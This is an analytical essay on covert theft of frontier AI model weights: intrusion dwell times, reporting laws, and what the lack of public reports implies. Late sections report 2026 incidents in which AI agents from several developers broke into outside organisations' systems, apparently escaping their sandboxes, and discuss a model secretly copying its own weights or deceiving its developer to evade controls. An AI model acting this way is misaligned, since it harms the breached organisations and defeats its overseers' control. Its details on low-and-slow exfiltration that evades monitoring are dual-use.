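Muffett's strongest argument is that even if nobody steals a company's weights, somebody else will publish a model that is just as good, and the secret will then be worthless. Meanwhile, secrecy will have slowed the company's research, and a more open rival will have moved ahead. He observed that less than two years after the LLaMA leak, people were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs. He thought RAND's recommendations would suit a company's personnel database, but called them "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights.

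His historical cases are closer to LLaMA than to a closed model. AT&T had to give researchers the source code, and a film studio has to send the film to everyone who pays to watch it. A laboratory can sell a closed model's answers without sending anyone the weights.

Cryptography also differs in that an encryption method is an idea short enough to fit on a page. In the 1990s, opponents of American export controls printed encryption code on T-shirts. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct machines. Muffett called this "poppycock" on his blog and predicted, presumably as a joke, that weights would appear on T-shirts by 2026. A trillion parameters, rounded so that each fits in one character, would fill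 100 million shirts at 10,000 characters a shirt. Cryptography is a better analogy for the techniques behind a model, which an engineer can memorize. Brundage suspects that protecting most of those techniques would cost too much, so he wants to concentrate on the weights.

The remaining claim is that an equally good open model will make the secret worthless. That may be true, but it only determines how long protection has to work. If an open equivalent appears after 18 months, the developer needs to keep its weights secret only until then, but a thief who takes them in the first week gains almost the whole 18 months. Even in Muffett's example, about twenty years passed before a free replacement for Unix was ready. His argument is also mainly about commercial competition. Someone worried about a dangerous capability may value a delay even if it brings the developer no profit, because others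 can use the time to prepare.

Brundage points out that the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect their most important cryptographic keys, and that billions of people rely on those keys every day without having access to them. He thinks weights could be similar, since almost all uses of a model, even by the developer's own researchers, don't require direct access to the weights. The comparison is encouraging, but a key is tiny and can stay inside a specialised device, whereas a developer has to load the weights of a popular model onto large numbers of processors. Valuable keys also get stolen. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes Storm-0558, in which intruders obtained a Microsoft key and used it to get into the accounts of dozens of organisations.

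Imperfect protection can also help. Nevo warned against fatalism, arguing that better security raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of organisations that could succeed. One way to raise them is to stack independent defences. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% for the two layers of SL3, 6% for the four of SL4 and 0.4% for the eight of SL5. These figures again depend heavily on the layers being independent, because eight layers that one administrator can switch off may protect no better than a single layer.

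Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. By RAND's figures, an OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, far less than the $78 million it took to train GPT-4, and an OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion. Security that stopped every OC4 operation could therefore have made GPT-4 a poor target for a thief able to train a similar model. This comparison may not hold for states, which reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than the total suggests. A state without enough advanced chips also can't train such a model at any reasonable price. Theft could remain cheaper than training for a few governments even after it had become impossible for everyone else.

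## Why a covert theft could go unnoticed

In each of the four known cases, the public learned of the leak because somebody put the files online. Someone who copies weights without publishing them gives the public nothing to notice. The public record would show four leaks whether thieves had taken ten models or 40, as long as they had published only four.

The public record of weight leaks is distorted by a selection effect, because the cases people see differ systematically from the ones they don't. People who publish weights want strangers to have them, while a spy or a competitor wants an advantage over others that publication would destroy. Known leaks are therefore mostly the work of enthusiasts.

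The public record of leaks also gives a misleading impression of attackers' skill. The known leakers used simple means, but this doesn't establish that only amateurs have taken weights, because an intelligence service would have little reason to publish weights it stole. Information about cyberattacks in general has the same gap. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and understand them well. He said they know less about OC3 attacks, and he described "huge uncertainty" about the classes above that.

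### What a thief gains by staying quiet

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that selling access to a stolen model, the obvious way to make money from it, wouldn't pay. A state such as Russia has too few processors to match OpenAI's prices. A thief might do better with an unreleased model, but the developer could then release it too and charge less. Offering the model to the public would also give the developer a chance to recognise it.

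The other uses don't require making the theft public. A government could train away the model's refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons development. It could also use the model to speed up its own AI research. In Banerjee's example, a developer has an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast, and a country that is behind steals it to catch up. The public might not even know the model existed.

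A thief could sell a copy to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts that many buyers would pay that much if open models are only a few months behind, and he assumes only countries racing to build advanced AI would be interested. Any buyer would have the same reasons as the thief to keep the purchase secret. A rival company could study the stolen model and train its own on the results, whereas selling the original under a new name would invite a lawsuit and probably criminal charges.

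Publicity has drawbacks even for a state that doesn't fear legal action. Banerjee mentions diplomatic damage and the likelihood that laboratories would tighten their security after a known theft. He isn't sure how much tighter security would matter, since a capable thief may get many chances. But an intruder who still has access to a laboratory can come back for the next model, so the access may be more valuable than any single copy.

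These arguments about incentives make a state's silence likely but not certain, and Banerjee calls his post hastily written. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, citing press reports about NSA and CIA hacking tools. Both losses became famous because somebody published the agencies' material. A government that cared more about hurting an American AI company than about using its model could likewise publish the weights.

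Extortionists have to reveal themselves too, but only to the victim. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). A criminal who had stolen weights could threaten to publish them. If the developer paid and the criminal did not publish them, the public might never hear of the theft.

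### SolarWinds

A thief's motive for silence matters only if the thief isn't caught quickly. The SolarWinds intrusion is a well-documented example of how long a capable state can go undetected. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the federal government confirmed that the intruder was Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

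The intruders targeted SolarWinds mainly to reach its customers. They tampered with the system that assembles the developers' code into a finished product, so the product contained a backdoor, a hidden way in, that was absent from the code the developers saw. The intruders did a test run in October 2019. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* dates the insertion of the real backdoor to 20 February 2020. From March to June, SolarWinds sent it to customers in ordinary software updates.

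The malicious program did nothing on a customer's network for about two weeks before it contacted its operators. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris that its messages looked like normal Orion traffic and that the intruders got antivirus software to ignore it. The operators picked the customers that interested them and worked on each by hand. Nevo's list of victims includes Microsoft, Cisco, the US Treasury, the Pentagon and FireEye, whose business is finding intruders.

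Nevo said that the backdoor reached 18,000 organisations and that the intruders chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published about five months after the discovery, gives lower figures. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tainted update, but some never installed it and others installed it on servers without internet access. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet address look-ups that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, but SecurityWeek reported that the US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. "About 100" is therefore probably a better figure for this route than "more than 200". The higher figure may include organisations that the same group reached in other ways, such as through firms that resell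 Microsoft's products.

Nevo put the period of undetected access in the SolarWinds attack at about 14 months. Other accounts give shorter or longer periods, mostly because their starting points differ. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December 2020.

| Starting point | Time until discovery |
|---|---|
| Intruders active in SolarWinds' own network, January 2019 or earlier | 23 months or more |
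| Test run in the system that assembles Orion, October 2019 | 14 months |
| First tainted updates reach customers, March 2020 | 9 months |

Nevo's figure matches the time since the test run. He applied it to the victim organisations, but customers hacked through the update can't have been exposed for more than about nine months, the period iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised* gave in December 2020. The 23 months are the most relevant comparison for an AI laboratory, because the intruders had to enter SolarWinds' own systems first and watched the company for at least nine months before they tried anything.

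A private company discovered the operation, not the US government. The Washington Times (2021) reported concern on the Senate intelligence committee that the government might never have found it on its own. Once investigators knew what to look for, they found the backdoor in one network after another.

They had much less success finding out what the intruders had taken. After months of work with two outside firms, SolarWinds still couldn't say when or how the intruders had first got in. It knew that they had created and moved files that probably contained source code, but it couldn't determine what was in them. GAO found that federal agencies had preserved their data unevenly, which limited the evidence. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* quotes GAO's warning that the intruder might still have undiscovered access to some networks.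 An AI laboratory could similarly be certain that a foreign service had been in its network but unable to establish whether it had taken the weights.

The exposure of the SolarWinds hack is limited evidence that a state theft of weights would eventually come out, because a thief who wants one company's weights has far fewer places to be caught. The hack became public within about two years of the intruders' entry, even though one of the world's best intelligence services took great care to hide it. But it had about 100 victims, and any of them could have exposed it. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an independent 1% chance of noticing the intruders. The chance that at least one would notice would be 63%, compared with 1% for a single victim.

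Nevo mentioned that while the Russian intrusion was under way, China was using a different weakness in SolarWinds' software to get into several government agencies. That attack was much more targeted, and hardly anyone talks about it. It still became known, so a narrow operation isn't guaranteed to stay secret.

### BRICKSTORM

The intrusion at SolarWinds, a supplier of network software, is now several years old. Google has since described a campaign against technology companies themselves in *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). The report covers intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, mostly at American law firms, online software providers, outsourcing companies and other technology firms. It attributes the campaign to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders had stayed undetected for 393 days on average.

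The intruders put the backdoor, called BRICKSTORM, on network appliances and similar equipment that can't run ordinary security software and that security teams often don't monitor or even have a record of. In many cases the victims' logs from the time of entry had expired before anyone started looking, so Mandiant couldn't establish how the intruders had got in. In several cases the intruders had also deleted the backdoor, and only old backups showed that it had been there. They installed a new backdoor on one victim's systems after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to stay dormant until a date months in the future.

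Much of the spying targeted the emails of particular people, including developers and system administrators. But in multiple cases the intruders also used genuine credentials to log in to the company's internal code repositories and download whole collections of code. This is fairly close to a theft of weights, because the target is a technology company's most valuable intellectual property and each download looks like the work of an authorised employee.

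Mandiant protects its customers' identities, so its report can't show whether any AI developer was among the victims. Source code is usually far smaller than a frontier model, so the downloads don't show that the same intruders could have removed terabytes unnoticed.

The list of victims is also incomplete. Google warned in September 2025 that companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, so some may still not know they were victims.

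### What the averages leave out

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Across all the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but that figure includes many criminals who announce themselves as soon as they have locked the victim's files. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. A spy who wanted weights could either break in or take a job under a false identity.

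The 393 days for BRICKSTORM are a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise considerably, while the other figures are medians, so we can't conclude that BRICKSTORM intruders typically stayed three times as long as other spies. The campaign also isn't a typical case, since it attracted attention for being unusually stealthy.

The longer an intrusion goes undetected, the more likely it is that the logs of the break-in will be gone. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. The median espionage intrusion goes undetected for longer than that, so in at least half of those cases a victim with 90-day logs would have lost the record of the break-in before discovering it. In an intrusion of 393 days, the logs would cover only the last three months. If the intruder had copied a model's weights in the first month and spent the rest of the time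 reading email, the victim could easily discover the spying without learning that the weights had been stolen.

These figures also leave out every intrusion that nobody has found, because dwell time can be measured only after discovery. Suppose that spies break into 100 companies, that 60 of the intrusions are eventually discovered, and that the median dwell time for those 60 is 122 days. The median for all 100 is the time it takes for 50 to be discovered, which is longer than the dwell time of most of the 60. If fewer than 50 are ever discovered, no median exists. Nobody knows what proportion of real intrusions are discovered, and Mandiant sees only those that its customers ask it to investigate.

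For the same reason, a rising median isn't necessarily bad news. Mandiant links the increase from 11 to 14 days to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed, up from 8% a year earlier. The median could have risen because spies became more active, or because investigators got better at finding spies who had been hiding for a long time.

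The victims' own staff discovered the intrusion in 52% of all cases, outsiders discovered it in 34%, and the attackers revealed it in 14%. A covert thief would not reveal the theft, and outsiders made about 40% of the discoveries in the remaining cases. Some outside warnings depend on a pattern across several victims, as when investigators of one BRICKSTORM intrusion learn what to look for elsewhere. A theft from a single laboratory would leave no such pattern, so discovery would depend more on the laboratory's own staff.

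### Attacks without public evidence

Some methods of attack are missing from the public record entirely. RAND looked for evidence that somebody had used each of its 38 methods successfully against a real target, but it made two exceptions. It included some methods, several of them specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented on them considered them new but likely. It also included a few advanced methods used by some states because several experts testified that such attacks had happened, although there was no public evidence of them.

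Someone working only from open sources would therefore leave out those last methods and conclude that a system is safe if it can stop everything on the public list. They also would not know which traces to look for, so even a careful search of published incidents might miss thefts that used these methods.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a historical example of how long a method can stay secret. Academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, around 1990. IBM later disclosed that its researchers had known about it since the 1970s. For more than a decade, anyone who judged the security of ciphers from the published literature was missing one of the most important attacks.

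Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is the most direct evidence that the public record is incomplete, but also the hardest to check, because the experts couldn't give details. People who work on secret threats for a living may also overestimate them. Still, the experts were comparing the public record with cases they knew about, which outsiders can't do, and they couldn't count attacks known only to the attacker.

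RAND's procedure leaned towards including attacks. If an expert called a method infeasible for some class of attacker and public cases proved otherwise, RAND disregarded the expert's judgment. Public evidence could hardly overrule an expert who called a method feasible, because a lack of public cases doesn't prove that there are no secret ones. This approach is reasonable for people who design defences, since overlooking a real method does more harm than preparing for an imaginary one. It is less suitable for estimating how often thefts occur.

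RAND also claims that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, but the study it cites, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, is about software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and the programs that exploit them. A flaw can stay unknown for years even if each intruder who uses it is caught within months. Mandiant's figure of 122 days is a better estimate of how long spies persist before they are caught, but there is no estimate for spies who are never caught.

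### Does the size of the weights give a thief away?

Most of this evidence comes from thefts of emails, documents and code, which are much smaller than frontier weights. An email archive can go unnoticed in a company's normal traffic, but a terabyte leaving a server that normally sends out short text replies should be conspicuous. This is a good reason not to apply the dwell times above directly to weight theft, since an intruder might read email for a year undetected but be caught within an hour of starting to copy a model.

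The large size of model weights protects them less the longer a thief can wait. Moving a terabyte in a single eight-hour night requires about 35 megabytes a second. Spread over 393 days, the same transfer is 2.5 gigabytes a day, less than the text of a million 500-word replies. A developer that watches only for sudden peaks would probably miss it. After its own breach, SolarWinds said it was improving its ability to detect "low and slow leaks". Compression weakens the protection further by reducing the amount of data a thief has to move.

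Developers can monitor where data goes as well as how much of it leaves. A server that holds weights needs to communicate with only a few known machines, so a connection to an unfamiliar address is suspicious however little data it carries. Even at SL2, RAND recommends that developers log all sensitive interactions with the weights and track every copy on their networks. A developer that does this well has a much better chance of noticing a theft than SolarWinds had. But network monitoring won't stop someone who carries a storage drive out of the building.

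The size of the weights is therefore a real obstacle to covert theft from a careful developer. Nevo also pointed out that states have failed to get some of the secrets they wanted, so even the best attackers don't always succeed. But any alarm would go off inside the company, so if the developer noticed the copying too late to stop it, only the developer and the thief would know, unless the developer chose to report the theft or was required to.

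## When a discovered theft would become public

A laboratory that finds an intruder on its network may be as unsure as SolarWinds was about what the intruder took. It could then truthfully announce it had no evidence of theft, even if its logs had expired before anyone read them.

Uncertainty also gives a company a defensible reason to wait. An early announcement may be wrong, and it alerts the intruder to the investigation. Meanwhile, the company has to decide who else should know, and the law often leaves that choice to it.

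### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 someone got into an internal online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The public learned of it on 4 July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in the New York Times. According to his sources, the intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the discussions but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the intruder didn't take any model weights.

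OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI.

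A company could justify not announcing a theft of weights by saying that no customer records were taken and that the thief acted alone. Weights aren't customer records, and the laws that make companies announce data breaches mostly protect personal information. But the company could be wrong that the thief acted alone, especially in the first weeks, because an intelligence service has good reason to pose as a private hacker.

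A newspaper reported the intrusion at OpenAI at least 14 months after the company told its employees about it at a meeting. OpenAI had several hundred employees at the time, so a large group can evidently keep an intrusion out of the press for more than a year. The news may have come out because so many people had heard it. A company that told only its security team and a few executives might keep the secret for much longer.

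### Must a developer report a theft that injures nobody?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model and the developer finds out. The service uses the model for its own research, and nobody gets hurt. Four sets of rules could require a report, but they differ on whether this theft qualifies.

| Rule | Must the developer report this theft? | Who receives reports | Deadline | Does the public see them? |
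|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents that the law covers | No, only anonymised yearly information from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents that the law covers | No, only an anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
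| EU code of practice, voluntary | Probably yes, if the developer signed the code | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days | No |
| US rule for listed companies | Yes, if the theft is material to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission | 4 business days after the company decides that the theft is material | Yes |

#### California

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), accessing, modifying or copying out a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The theft in the example therefore doesn't qualify.

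Under SB 53, a weight theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. So if terrorists stole a model that could help them make a biological weapon, SB 53, read literally, would not require the developer to warn anybody until the first injury, though most developers would presumably call the police anyway.

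Two other parts of the definition could cover a theft without injuries, though only in unusual cases. One concerns harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law counts intangible property, so weights could qualify. However, the harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model takes certain actions, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A theft by human spies wouldn't meet this condition, however much the weights were worth.

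Even if an AI agent stole the weights on its own initiative, lawyers could argue about whether the developer had lost property, since it would still have a copy. A fall in the developer's own market value wouldn't count toward the billion-dollar threshold, according to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly.

The remaining possibility is that a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that secretly copied its own weights out of the developer's systems might fit this description, even if nobody was hurt.

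SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest model known to have leaked, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ by Meta's account, so all four known leaks would have fallen outside the law even if they had caused an injury. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

A developer that must report an incident has 15 days from discovering it. The public can't obtain the report, because the law exempts it from California's public records act. Officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The California Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and combined information, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's security or trade secrets. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page gives 1 January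 2027 as the first due date. A count of zero in that first report would not rule out thefts that had injured nobody.

The law bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its own published safety framework, which must describe how the company secures unreleased weights. A developer that had lost such weights could stay silent, but claiming that its protections had worked could be illegal unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. An explicit denial is therefore slightly better evidence than silence, at least when it comes from a large developer and concerns something the framework covers.

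#### New York

New York came closer to requiring a report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a broader version of the RAISE Act, which defined a safety incident as an event that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and included the compromise or release of weights as an example. Under that wording, the theft of a dangerous model could have required a report even if no one had yet been injured.

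On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's requirements for frontier AI developers, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same injury condition, threshold of 10²⁶ operations and rule about lost equity as California's law.

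The main difference is speed, since a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. The second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. Under the Act, a court can impose at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; DWT incorrectly describes the penalties as starting at $1 million. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face these penalties, and most of them could easily pay.

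New York exempts the reports from its freedom of information law. The first anonymised yearly report is due in January 2028, so an incident in early 2027 might not appear, even as part of a total, for about a year. The new office may consider further reporting requirements, and could perhaps bring back reports of thefts that cause no injuries. Such a rule might not survive a legal challenge, because the legislature had just removed the broader definition. The whole Act may not survive, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

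#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the four that mentions weight theft without requiring an injury or a financial loss. Developers who sign the code promise, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days. They must also report a breach they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood", so a laboratory with poor logs can't wait for proof.

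The wording leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers thefts by people. It applies if the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach, and the five days start when the developer becomes aware of this involvement. That language fits a model that attacks someone or copies itself better than it fits a person stealing a model file. But the glossary defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor", which would make little sense if thefts by people didn't count.

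The AI Act, the law behind the code, defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A developer could therefore argue that a theft isn't a serious incident until it causes one of these harms. A regulator could reply that the loss of the weights is itself serious harm to property. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

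The code is also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. Meta still has to report serious incidents under the Act, but the code's five-day commitment doesn't bind it. The Commission has had the power to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026.

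European reports would stay confidential too. The AI Office handles them under the Act's confidentiality article, and the code asks developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but not to publish incident reports. If a signatory reported a theft, the AI Office would know within a week, but the public might never find out.

#### Companies listed in the United States

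Of the four, only the American rule for listed companies produces a public document. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, adopted it in July 2023. A company must disclose a cyber incident on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. "Material" means, roughly, that a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. The theft of a trade secret can be material even if nobody is hurt.

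The four days start when the company decides that the theft is material, which may take some time. The rule forbids "unreasonable delay" in making that decision but sets no number of days. A very large company might also conclude in good faith that losing one model isn't material, particularly if it expects to replace the model within months. The announcement has to cover the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of the incident, but the company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. It might refer only to stolen "intellectual property", leaving outsiders to guess whether that included weights.

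Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX (which owns the developer of Grok) are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private at the end of September 2026, so the rule did not apply to them. Going public would make either company subject to it.

### Delay with the government's approval

The SEC rule also lets the government postpone an announcement. If the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company may wait up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend this by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days on national security grounds. Any delay beyond these 120 days requires a special order from the SEC. With all three delays, a company that spent three weeks deciding that a theft was material could stay silent for almost five months without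 breaking the rule.

F5, an American company whose equipment manages and protects network traffic, used this provision in 2025. It learned on 9 August that a state's hackers had been in its systems. On 12 September the Department of Justice determined that a delay was warranted, and F5 announced the breach on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. The Department's decision came 34 days after the discovery, so the approved delay accounts for only about half of the wait.

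The hackers had taken some of F5's source code and information about flaws that the company hadn't yet fixed. The case resembles a theft of weights in that a state stole a technology company's intellectual property and the public found out from the company, though no weights are known to have been taken. F5's customers needed to protect equipment that the thieves now understood better, which gave the company a reason to disclose the theft that an AI laboratory might lack. After a theft of weights, a chatbot's users would have no updates to install or passwords to change.

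### Who spoke first in 2026

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The developers were responsible for these intrusions, and none is a known theft of weights, but the cases still help measure how soon AI companies disclose embarrassing security failures.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI learned on 20 July, four days after the announcement, that its agents were the likely attackers, and it said so publicly soon afterwards.

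KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The likely reason is that the attack caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. KQED partly attributes the gap to an exemption for safety evaluations, but that exemption applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

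Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company appears to have gone public before any of the victims did. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) on 10 August, House Democrats also described both OpenAI and Anthropic as having announced the hacks themselves. Anthropic's earliest breach was three to four months old when the company disclosed it, though the company may have known about it for only part of that time.

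At the time of the Hugging Face attack, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped its containment. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean that nothing similar had happened to them. By the end of September, Google and Meta had both said they had seen similar behaviour from their agents, as Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story. The warning was right if any of these incidents took place before July, but Reuters gave no dates for them.

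| Case | Company learned of it | Public learned of it | Delay | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | April 2023 or earlier | 4 July 2024 | At least 14 months | A journalist |
| F5 | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 67 days | The company |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI on 20 July 2026, Hugging Face earlier | 16 July 2026 | 3 to 5 days after the attack | The victim |
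| Anthropic's models at three organisations | No known date | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months after the earliest breach | The company, apparently |
| Google's agents | No known date | By the end of September 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |

The fastest disclosure came from a victim that had caught the intruder itself and had done nothing wrong. A laboratory that lost its weights would be a victim too, but it would have to admit that it had failed to protect its most valuable asset. The OpenAI forum breach is probably the closest precedent, because the company was the only victim and no customer had lost anything, and it has the longest delay in the table. Like the figures for dwell time, these delays leave out every case that is still secret.

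### Representative Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked how they protect their weights and requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to them. Alper, who saw the letters before their contents were public, reported that the companies had not immediately responded. As of early December 2026, no answer from any of the five appears to be public.

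In the same story, Alper said that few cases are known of malicious actors stealing model weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs (distillation). A journalist can count only the thefts that somebody has disclosed. Developers also have more reason to disclose distillation than weight theft, because they can blame a foreign competitor and ask the government for help without admitting that anyone broke in.

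Full answers would be valuable even if every attempt had failed, because they could show whether states have seriously tried to steal weights. But the letters asked only for *known* attempts, so a company with poor monitoring could honestly report fewer than one with good monitoring. The shortest of the five lists would therefore not necessarily come from the company with the best security.

Congress may also learn things that it can't publish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint House report on Chinese AI models on 20 November. One of its five findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and none of the five headings mentions stolen weights. But the report has a classified annex, and evidence of a state theft could well be classified.

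Khanna could only request the records, because his party was in the minority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January 2027, a Democratic-led committee could subpoena the same records. A company would then have to hand them over or go to court, but the committee would decide how much to make public.

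## Calculating what the absence of known theft is worth

Unless a committee obtains the laboratories' records, outsiders know only that nobody has publicly confirmed a covert theft of a leading closed model's weights. They can still calculate how much the lack of a confirmed case should change their views. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values, but the arithmetic shows which inputs matter.

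### The chance that a theft becomes public

The public usually hears of a covert theft only if the developer detects the intrusion and confirms that the intruder took weights, and somebody then discloses the theft. Suppose the chance of detection is 50%, the chance of confirmation after detection is 50%, and the chance of disclosure after confirmation is 40%. The publication probability d is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the public would hear of one theft in ten.

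Because d is the product of these chances, it can't be higher than the lowest of them. In this example, a law that forced developers to publish every confirmed theft would raise d only from 0.1 to 0.25, because three quarters of thefts would still go unconfirmed.

Even good monitoring may catch only part of an intrusion. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems, then reported the flaws through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had not accessed source code or weights.

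Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for other companies, took longer to establish its losses. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026 and announced three days later that it had found no sign of lost model data. On 9 November it published a longer list of what intruders had reached, including unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. The first announcement may have been correct, since intruders could have reached the weights in a second break-in on 24 October. But UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg story, links the unfinished models to the first break-in. If that is right, the company took about a month to find out that intruders had reached them.

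A theft can also become public without the developer's help, for example if a defector reveals it. If such routes have an independent 10% chance of exposing a theft, d rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

### Applying Bayes' rule to silence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a theft has happened, before considering the lack of reports. Imagine 1,000 possible histories that match this belief, 300 with a theft and 700 without. If d is 0.2, the public hears of the theft in 60 of the 300. No report has appeared, so we can rule out those 60, which leaves 240 with a theft and 700 without. The chance of a theft is now 240/940, or about 26%.

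In general, if the belief beforehand (the prior) is P, the belief after hearing nothing is P(1 − d) / (1 − Pd).

| Prior belief in a theft | After silence, d = 0.05 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 29% | 28% | 26% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 64% |

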